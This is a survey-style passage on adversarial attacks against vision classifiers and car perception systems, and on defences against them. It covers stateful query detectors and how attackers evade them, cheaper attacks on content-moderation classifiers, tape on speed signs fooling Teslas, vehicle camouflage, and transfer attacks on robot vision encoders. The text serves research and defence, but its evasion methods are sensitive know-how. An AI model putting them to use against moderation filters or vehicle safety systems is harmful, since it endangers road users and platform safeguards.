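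They tried several defences on recorded night scenes, using an attack meant to make cars look farther away from a network called md4all.

| Defence | Remaining shift | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | – |
| Flare removal, Flare7K++ | 21.5% | time per frame rises from 14.6 to about 170 ms |
| Flare removal, MFDNet | 19.6% | about 50 ms per frame; can also erase real headlights |
| Brightening dark images, Retinexformer | 15.9% | shifts estimates by 7.8% with no attack |
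| Training on scratched images | 20.2% | error with no attack rises from 13.9% to 19.8% |

At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost 3 metres in 170 milliseconds. For the last row, the attacker designed new scratches against the retrained network. He and colleagues conclude that defenders probably need to check the lens itself. LiDAR or radar might also catch the error, depending on how much weight the car gives to its camera.

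## 2019–2026: noticing and pricing the attacker's queries

An attacker who searches for an adversarial example usually sends the model hundreds or thousands of versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were on average 20 to 380 times closer together, by ℓ2 distance, than random pairs of photographs. A defender who keeps a record of past queries can look for this pattern, which is missed when each image is checked on its own.

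### Remembering earlier queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping such a record for each user account. Their detector works as follows:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, converts each query into a list of 256 numbers. Its training gives similar lists to an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and different lists to different images.
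2. The detector finds the 50 stored queries closest to the new one and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The service closes the account, and the detector clears its record.

The lists take less space than the images, and the service doesn't have to keep its users' pictures. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a customer who sends 1,000 ordinary images can expect about one false alarm and could lose their account as a result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

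In tests of the detector against targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, the Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but the attacker would have needed a new account after every alarm.

Both results work out to one alarm per 51 queries. This is the highest rate the design allows, because the detector needs 50 stored queries before it can check the next one, a limit that *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) also points out. The detector therefore flagged these attacks at almost every opportunity. When Chen and colleagues disguised the second attack's queries, that attack still set off at least 100 alarms on average.

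The method can't detect a transfer attack, because such an attack sends the target no trial queries. Chen and colleagues suggest combining the method with a network trained on adversarial examples from several other networks.

### Fingerprints instead of distances

Closing accounts doesn't stop an attacker who has many of them and can continue the attack from another, so Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to reject individual queries, whichever account they come from. Blacklight uses a hash function, which turns data into a number that looks random. The same data always gives the same number, but nobody can work out the data from the number.

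1. Blacklight rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 50 brightness levels, so most small changes disappear.
2. It writes the values in a single row and slides a window along it, one value at a time. The window covers 20 values for CIFAR-10 images and 50 for ImageNet photographs.
3. It hashes the contents of each window together with a secret random value, so an attacker can't predict the result.
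4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. It rejects the query if more than 25 of these hashes match a stored fingerprint.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows. If an attacker changes one value enough to change how it rounds, at most 20 windows change. On average, this replaces less than one of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint, so the new image still matches the old one.

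The table compares the two detectors on CIFAR-10. An attack counts as successful if it finished within 100,000 queries despite repeatedly triggering the defence.

| Attack | Queries detected, Chen and colleagues | Queries detected, Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded, Chen and colleagues | Attacks that succeeded, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
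| Ilyas and colleagues, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| Corner search | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The earlier detector looks worse here than it is, because it can detect at most one query in 51, or 1.96%. That rate is enough if the attacker loses an account with each alarm, unless accounts are cheap.

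Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight on handwritten digits, road signs and ImageNet. It detected every attack before the attack finished, usually within seven queries, though the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48.

Blacklight also needs little storage and computation. A fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so a million of them fit in 2 gigabytes. Comparing one ImageNet photograph directly with a million stored images took 23 minutes, while checking a fingerprint against 100,000 others took a few milliseconds. The service can delete old fingerprints every day. An attacker could stop at each rejection and continue after the next deletion, but even the fastest attack would then take about three years.

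Blacklight wrongly rejected fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images, and rejecting an image harms a customer much less than closing their account. But that rate comes from standard test datasets, and it might be higher for customers who upload bursts of photos or successive video frames.

When attackers could make changes four times as large as usual, Blacklight detected only 40% of Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks. Lowering its matching threshold from 25 matches to 15 raised detection to 95% for the Boundary Attack, but detection stayed at 40% for HopSkipJump and false alarms rose to 0.74%. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rates of a general class of such defences, and argue that all of them must trade detection against false alarms.

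Researchers later defeated defences of this kind with attacks adapted to them. FastDrop, which needs only a few queries, mostly evaded Blacklight without any adaptation.

### When some answers cost more than others

Most researchers measure the cost of an attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for many security systems. Suppose a social network uses a classifier to block prohibited images. An attacker can upload many pictures that the classifier considers harmless, but each one that it flags as prohibited brings the account closer to suspension. The cost of an attack is then

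$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of queries and $c_0$ is the base price of each. $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number of queries the classifier flags, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra price of each flagged query.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from platforms' published rules that a flagged query is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad for an attacker as an ordinary one. In 2023, Meta blocked an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photos in one album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day.

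The classifier flags at least half of the queries in existing label-only attacks, because the attacker keeps testing both sides of the decision boundary. For example, a binary search for the boundary among 1,000 possible positions takes about ten queries, and the classifier flags about five of them. An attacker could instead start on the harmless side and move one position at a time towards the original image. This takes up to 1,000 queries, but the search ends at the first flagged one. The problem is the same as a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you have only one egg.

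The change helps OPT most, because OPT uses nearly all its queries to measure distances. It helps Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump less, because each single test they make near the boundary has about an even chance of being flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore also built a version of HopSkipJump that estimates slopes the way OPT does.

The table applies the cost formula to their tests on an ImageNet network, where each attack had to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10. An ordinary query costs 1 unit, and the last two columns use two different costs for a flagged query.

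| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Cost at 1,000 per flagged query | Cost at 10,000 per flagged query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 0.95 million | 9.5 million |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 1.5 million | 15.3 million |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 3.8 million | 38.4 million |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 5.0 million | 49.8 million |
| OPT, redesigned | about 1.67 million | 686 | 2.4 million | 8.5 million |
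| HopSkipJump, redesigned | about 1.13 million | 611 | 1.7 million | 7.2 million |

The four original attacks rank in the same order at any prices, because an attack that makes fewer queries in total also makes fewer flagged ones. The redesigned attacks are by far the most expensive if all queries cost the same, but the cheapest if a flagged query costs 10,000. The redesigned HopSkipJump becomes cheaper than the original when a flagged query costs about 3,300, and the redesigned OPT does so at about 6,300. Both prices fall within the estimated range, so the estimate is too rough to show which attack would be cheapest in practice.

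The case is clearer for RayS, which works under an ℓ∞ limit. One redesigned version reduced flagged queries from 244 to about 138 and made slightly fewer ordinary ones, so it improves on the original however the two kinds of query are weighted.

Debenedetti and colleagues then tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries, and the service flagged 172 of them. A redesigned version needed 311, but the service flagged only 79. If an attacker loses an account after seven violations, the original attack takes 25 accounts and the redesigned one takes 12. The median change to an image was 32 brightness levels, which is visible.

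*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries would alert a defender. The redesigned attacks in the table still make more than 600 such queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises the redesigned attacks for sending enormous numbers of ordinary queries, which also have a cost. The formula includes that cost, but Debenedetti and colleagues often set it to zero when comparing attacks. *Rewriting the Budget* proposes attacks that minimise the combined cost of flagged and ordinary queries.

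### Between the uploaded file and the network

Researchers usually test an attack on a network that receives exactly the pixels they send. A real service may first crop, resize or compress the image without telling the user how. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much such preprocessing hinders label-only attacks.

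A service might shrink a photo from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping about one pixel in 21 and discarding the rest. An attacker who doesn't know this wastes most of the perturbation on pixels that never reach the network. If two queries differ only in discarded pixels, the network receives the same image twice, and the attacker learns nothing from the second query.

The table gives the average ℓ2 distance that untargeted HopSkipJump reached on an ImageNet network. The attacker in the last column knows what happens to the image and accounts for it.

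| Step before the network | Attacker doesn't know | Attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels wide | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, blending neighbouring pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Reduce each colour to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |

Sitawarin and colleagues say that hidden preprocessing makes attacks up to seven times less effective, which corresponds to the rise from 3.6 to 25.5. But much of that rise comes from image size. The larger photo has 21 times as many pixels, so the same typical change per pixel gives an ℓ2 distance 4.6 times as large. The typical change per colour value rises only from about 2.4 to 3.7 brightness levels. Comparing the two columns is fairer because both attackers start with images of the same size. In that comparison,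 the perturbation is more than four times as large when the attacker doesn't know about the shrinking and six times as large when the attacker doesn't know about the JPEG compression.

These steps don't protect a service once the attacker knows about them. An attacker who knew about JPEG compression needed a smaller change than on the network without it, probably because the compression's rounding can magnify a small change.

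Sitawarin and colleagues also showed that an attacker can identify the steps by guessing a setting and testing the guess with a few specially made images. On models hosted by Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, this took an average of 52 queries for cropping, 70 for JPEG compression, 49 for the most common kinds of resizing and 632 for resizing to an arbitrary size. The attacker has to do this only once per service. An attack without this knowledge stopped improving after about 10,000 queries, so making more queries does not make up for lacking it.

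Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that knowing the preprocessing matters more than having a better attack. In their tests, this held for resizing, where the weakest informed attack beat the strongest uninformed one, but not for cropping, where uninformed HopSkipJump (4.2) beat informed Sign-OPT (5.8; lower is better).

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that many earlier tests of transfer attacks skipped the target model's normal resizing and cropping, and that the attacks did worse when these steps were restored.

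Saving an image can undo an attack because the file stores each value as a whole brightness level, which requires rounding. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, tested 20 attack programs and found that rounding lowered the success rate of 14. For eight of those, the rate dropped by more than 50 percentage points, and it could fall from 100% to 10%. Only the fast gradient sign method had settings that could avoid the loss entirely, presumably because the attacker can set its step size to a whole number of levels. Bu and colleagues also built a score-based search that tries only whole levels, and it succeeded on nearly every image.

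Rounding also hides small improvements from an attacker during the search. Against the commercial detector of sexual images, RayS could detect progress only when the largest pixel change fell by at least one whole level. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this is why the detector was harder to fool than the networks they ran themselves.

### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by whether the attacker can send the model trial queries, how much information its answers contain, and how much data the attacker has and how closely that data matches the model's training data. They found that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that assumed less access or data.

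ODS-RGF is an attack that uses confidence scores and four substitute models. Its developers compared it with Square Attack, which used no substitute models. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way they could. They made adversarial examples on the substitutes, tried them on the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images whose adversarial examples had failed to transfer.

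| Attack | Substitute models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | four | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs fewer queries than the original Square Attack but more than ten times as many as the version with the same resources. A typical image may have taken far fewer queries than the average of 117. If 95 images in 100 transferred at the first attempt and the other five took 2,317 queries each, the average would also be 117.

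Researchers also often make unrealistic assumptions about what a service returns. According to Suya and colleagues, most commercial services in 2023 returned confidence scores for only the few likeliest labels, and Clarifai returned at most 200. Yet they found only one attack designed for this situation, by Ilyas and colleagues. Suya's group adapted Square Attack to work from the top label and its score, and it did better than Ilyas's attack in targeted tests. But Sign Flip Attack, which uses only the label, mostly did better still. An attacker who also sees the score should never do worse than one who sees only the label, since they can ignore the score, so attacks on this kind of service probably have room to improve.

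None of the 164 attacks assumes that the attacker has many images from a different source than the target's training data. A real attacker could easily collect such images from the internet, but would rarely have access to a company's private data.

Transfer attacks need a different measure of effort, because the attacker does the work on their own computer. Researchers usually run each attack for the same number of steps, even though a step takes much longer in some attacks than in others. In tests of targeted attacks by Suya and colleagues, SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM after the same number of steps. But MIDI-FGSM runs nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had the same amount of time. Its success rate rose from under 20% at the usual 40 steps to nearly 80% when it ran for longer.

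## 2019–2026: tests on commercial cars and other deployed systems

An attack that fools a detector may still have no effect on a car, because the car's software may combine many frames, use other sensors or check a map. Manufacturers seldom publish how this software works, so researchers have to test an attack on the finished product to find out whether it works.

### Stickers and a television against a Tesla

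Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, described an early test of this kind in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The car was a Model S 75 running software version 2018.6.1. The team had broken into the car's driver-assistance computer, so they could feed images to its neural networks and read the outputs. Someone using the finished attacks on another car would not need to break into its computer.

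The car used a camera and a neural network to decide when to run its wipers. The network gave each image a rain score between 0 and 1. Testing an image took at least a second, which ruled out methods that needed many queries. The 384,000 queries that ZOO could use on one ImageNet photograph would have taken more than four days. The team instead used particle swarm optimisation, the method from the spectacle attack on Face++, with 50 patterns of noise. This raised one image's score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the wipers started.

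To attack from outside the car, the team put a television in front of the windscreen and searched for a pattern to show, using the car's camera and rain score to judge each attempt. Scattered black and white dots had little effect, but a computer-generated texture called Worley noise turned the wipers on, possibly because it can look like water.

The team also attacked the car's lane recognition. To hide a lane line, they needed patches so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice them. Creating a false lane was easier, since three small squares in an image file were enough for the network to report a lane with high confidence. The team then put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. With automatic steering on, the car followed the stickers as if they continued its lane and drove into the oncoming lane. The team did not report how many attempts they made or how many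 succeeded.

Tencent Keen Security Lab also published Tesla's replies. Tesla said that drivers would not meet a television directly in front of the windscreen. It called the lane test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override the system with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Tesla did not dispute in this reply that the car misread the road, and its argument depends on the driver noticing the error in time. The Register (2019) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, praising "solid work by Keen".

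### A speed limit changed with tape

In 2020 the security company McAfee published tests on two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X, which read road signs with a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system. McAfee's researchers designed stickers that made their own webcam classifier misread a 35-mile-an-hour sign. The same stickers fooled the cars. The researchers then removed stickers to see how few they needed, and ended up with one strip of black tape about two inches long. The tape extended the middle bar of the 3, and the car displayed a limit of 85.

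The researchers then checked whether the mistake could affect the car's speed. On these cars, double-tapping the cruise-control lever could set the speed to the limit the car had read. The test car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, which conflicts with McAfee's account.

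Mobileye told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign could fool a person too, and that it did not consider this an attack. It added that self-driving cars would also use other sources, such as crowdsourced maps. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign, although McAfee tested it only briefly.

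Mobileye's argument is reasonable, since the tape makes a 3 look more like an 8. But the car accepted a limit of 85 on an ordinary street, which a driver who misread the sign would probably have doubted. Checking the reading against a map of the usual limits could have caught the error.

*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* reports that a traffic sign projected from a drone made a Mobileye 630 PRO (2021) issue a false notification.

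### Four cars on a rooftop

These demonstrations show that an attack can work on a particular product, but not how well published attacks work on cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on four cars. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which result belongs to which car. The four are among these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

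Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector and that had already fooled models they weren't designed on in physical tests. One was RP2, the stop-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and the others came from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three after consulting the original researchers. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each pattern on two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

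The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. For each combination of car, sign and pattern, the researchers drove towards the sign three times at 5 miles an hour, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Two of the cars recognised stop signs, and three recognised speed limits. All of them displayed the unaltered signs every time.

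| Attack | Transfer rate in the original tests | Designed on | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, 25 mph sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP2 | 18.9% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
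| *Fooling the Eyes* | 89.8% | YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| *Fooling the Eyes* | 89.8% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The attacks' developers had reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar models. The attack with the best published rate failed on every car, although its developers had used it to fool one unnamed commercial car.

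The two successful attacks worked in every run, and both hid the stop sign from Car 2. Why Car 2 was vulnerable is unknown because its software is secret. Wang and colleagues suggest that the carmaker may have tuned stop-sign recognition to avoid false alarms, or may have been slow to adopt newer networks. Every run used the same software and the same sign in similar light, so a pattern that worked once was likely to work again.

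Three runs are too few to measure a success rate for any one combination, because an attack that works half the time will still fail all three runs one time in eight. But the other 28 combinations failed in all 84 runs, so most of these attacks must be weak against these cars.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, while the tests covered one model from each of four brands.

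### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view, which could explain some of the failures. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. In every test, Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, but Car 1 did not keep it at all. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds.

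With such a memory, a car needs to recognise a sign only once. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, while an attacker who wants the car to report a false sign needs only one success. If the car has $m$ independent chances, and $h_j$ and $a_j$ are the probabilities that hiding a sign and inventing one work at moment $j$, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j)$$

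Suppose the car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each chance hides it all 20 times with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. A false sign that the car detects only 10% of the time at each chance gets into its memory with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

Real frames are not independent, because two frames taken a moment apart show nearly the same picture. A sign that is hidden in one is probably hidden in the next. At the extreme, where an attack either succeeds at all 20 moments or fails at all of them, hiding a sign works 90% of the time and the false sign works 10% of the time. Real attacks probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

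Wang and colleagues used these formulas to reassess the published attacks. They photographed printed stop signs outdoors and measured how often each pattern hid the sign from the research model it was designed to fool.

| Distance | RP2 | *Seeing isn't Believing* | *Fooling the Eyes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
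| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average over frames | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimate with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The estimates in the last row depend on how long a car must see a sign to remember it. At 25 miles an hour, a car crosses each five-metre range in about 0.45 seconds. If it needs that long to remember a sign, it has one chance to do so in each range, and multiplying RP2's six rates gives the attack a success rate of only 0.65%. At 35 miles an hour, a car that needs a full second has about two chances in 30 metres, and the estimate rises to 20%. The rooftop tests showed that one second is enough, but not whether a shorter time would be. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 miles an hour.

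Accounting for memory can also reverse which attack appears stronger. *Seeing isn't Believing* describes patterns that hide stop signs and patterns that make a detector report false ones. With full access to the detector, hiding worked in about three times as many frames as creating a false sign. When memory is included, the estimated success rates are 87.6% for false signs and 45.1% for hiding. On unfamiliar research models, they are 64.2% and 12.4%. Wang and colleagues did not try false signs on the four cars, but the sign projected from a drone did work on a commercial system.

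The results from the cars only partly fit this explanation. Car 1 resisted every attack although it has no memory, while Car 2, which has one, was the only car fooled. Memory can't explain why Car 2's stop-sign recognition was so weak. The slow speed of the test also made the sign harder to hide than it would be on a road. Fifty metres takes 22 seconds at 5 miles an hour but about 3 seconds at 35, so the cars in the test had seven times as many chances to recognise the sign.

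### Camouflage seen by six cameras

The sign tests concerned a display for the driver. Newer research systems merge images from several cameras into a map of features seen from above, known as a bird's-eye view, and look for objects around the car in that map. A patch on one side of a vehicle may be hidden from most of the cameras, so attackers have tried covering the whole vehicle.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, designed a pattern for an entire car. They rendered each simulated street scene with and without the camouflaged car and passed both versions through the detector BEVFormer, which produced a bird's-eye-view map of each. They then used gradients to adjust the pattern so that the two maps were as similar as possible around the car's position, as if no car were there. The car takes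 up only about 3% of the map, and comparing the whole map produced almost no effect.

The researchers printed the pattern, stuck it to a full-size Audi and photographed the car from various angles and distances with a six-camera rig. The table shows how often the camouflage hid the car in cases where the detector had found it in normal paint. CNCA is an earlier camouflage designed against single-camera detectors.

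| Detector | CNCA | Camouflage by Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base, used to design the pattern | 30.00% | 49.60% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.49% | 46.99% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.80% | 64.41% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 34.99% | 42.13% |

The camouflage worked 51.18% of the time on average against the three detectors that the attackers had not used to design it. These detectors are open research models, and the test treated each photograph separately. A car that tracks other vehicles over time would have more chances to detect the Audi. If it had five independent chances, the camouflage would work all five times with a probability of only 3.5%, but consecutive views are not independent.

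Adversarial training helped in simulation. The camouflage cut BEVFormer-base's average precision from 0.618 to 0.191, and retraining on 500 camouflaged images brought it back to 0.615. BEVFormer-small recovered only from 0.285 to 0.479, compared with 0.721 for a car without camouflage. Lyu and colleagues used the same camouflage for training and testing, so a new pattern designed against the retrained networks might reduce their precision more.

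### From a wrong detection to a crash

A missed object matters only if it changes how the car drives. Researchers measure this with closed-loop tests, in which the car's steering and braking affect what its sensors record next. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in the CARLA simulator on Transfuser and Interfuser. Both are end-to-end systems, meaning they are trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving decisions.

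The researchers simulated three attacks, targeting only the cameras. The first blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. The second added the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference can produce. The third slightly altered the image files so that detectors reported objects that weren't there. None of the attackers could query the driving system or see its weights.

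In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%. This score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of the route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6.

A car that stops safely after 1% of the route scores 1 out of 100, so a 99% drop in score doesn't mean that 99% of journeys end in a crash. Sahu and colleagues used a single simulated route of 1,130 metres with dense traffic. Their most useful finding is that attacking only some of the frames could still cause severe failures, so occasional clean images don't necessarily protect a car. They also trained a network to recognise the three attacks by comparing overlapping camera views and consecutive frames.

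Designers often add sensors so that one can correct another, but this can fail. In the LiDAR experiments described earlier, systems ignored a pedestrian because the matching laser points were missing, even though the camera had found the pedestrian. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' sensors in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* and found that most attacked a single sensor and few examined how a car combines its sensors.

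Khan and colleagues argue that attackers can also target the rules for combining sensor data. If a system confirms an object only when two sensors detect it, an attacker can try to fool both in the same way. In a simulation, the researchers combined an infrared laser with false LiDAR points to make the system detect an object that wasn't there. They did not test the attack on a car, where the attacker would have to aim both signals at a moving target and time them correctly. They also list limited real-world testing as a weakness of the field.

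### Robots guided by vision-language models

Some robots use a model that chooses their actions based on camera images and a written instruction. Many such models interpret images with a ready-made encoder, such as CLIP, which converts an image into a list of numbers for the rest of the system to use. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, point out that a weakness in a shared encoder carries over to every system built on it. An attacker could therefore carry out a form of transfer attack by designing an image on a public encoder and using it against a robot whose other software is private.

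There is less research on vision-language encoders than on older vision systems. Of the 29 adversarial attacks on robot vision that Li and colleagues tabulate, 20 assume white-box access and only one, AnyAttack, targets one of these encoders. AnyAttack alters image files. To fool a robot's camera, an attacker would also have to solve the distance, lighting and printing problems that earlier attackers of road signs faced.

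A robot that misperceives an object can also cause harm while following a harmless instruction. If an altered label makes it mistake a bottle of cleaning fluid for water, it could bring the cleaning fluid when told "bring me the water". Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, therefore argue that checking the text of instructions is not enough. They recommend checking whether a planned action is physically safe, and adding hardware safeguards that can block dangerous commands.

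A limit on a robot arm's force or speed works whether the mistake came from an attack, a dirty lens or a software fault, but it does not help the robot choose the right bottle. Both works are surveys, so they give reasons to expect such attacks but no new measurements of how often the attacks would succeed on a particular robot.

### Do real attackers use any of this?

Some security researchers think adversarial examples pose little danger in practice. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, so companies have had little reason to prioritise defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example.

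Apruzzese and colleagues also examined data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these differed from anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found evasion tricks that had been known for decades.

Their description of Facebook's spam filter suggests why query-based attacks may be hard to use. The filter has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision depends on several layers and takes time, and an attacker who gets no immediate answer from the model has no clear label to guide a search.

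Query counts can also be a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an automated search. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted people's time.

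Attackers arguably have simpler options against cars. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can remove or cover it, which works on people as well. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* said that Tencent's lane test fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. McAfee called its own work "highly academic" at the time but could imagine someone using such an attack to cause harm.

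The case for concern is that inexpensive materials can reliably fool some commercial products. McAfee needed only a strip of tape, and two published patterns hid a stop sign from one recent car in every run. Tape on a speed limit sign also differs from a missing sign because passers-by may not notice it and it will not affect most drivers. After the McAfee test, Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told CBS News that it showed the danger of relying too heavily on such technology. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, said the weakness was not specific to Tesla or Mobileye, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020).

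The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Apruzzese and colleagues object mainly to research that assumes an attacker with unlimited access, and the tape attack required neither gradients nor knowledge of the car's network. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) likewise considers an attacker who changes a file at random and keeps the best result. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients. It describes simple changes made without queries as the most practical attack.

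Evidence about whether attackers use these methods is hard to collect. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented their work in 2023, they answered the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of Tencent's research, but a manufacturer might not recognise an altered sign as the cause of a crash. An incident database would also miss a fraudulent page that got past a filter unnoticed.
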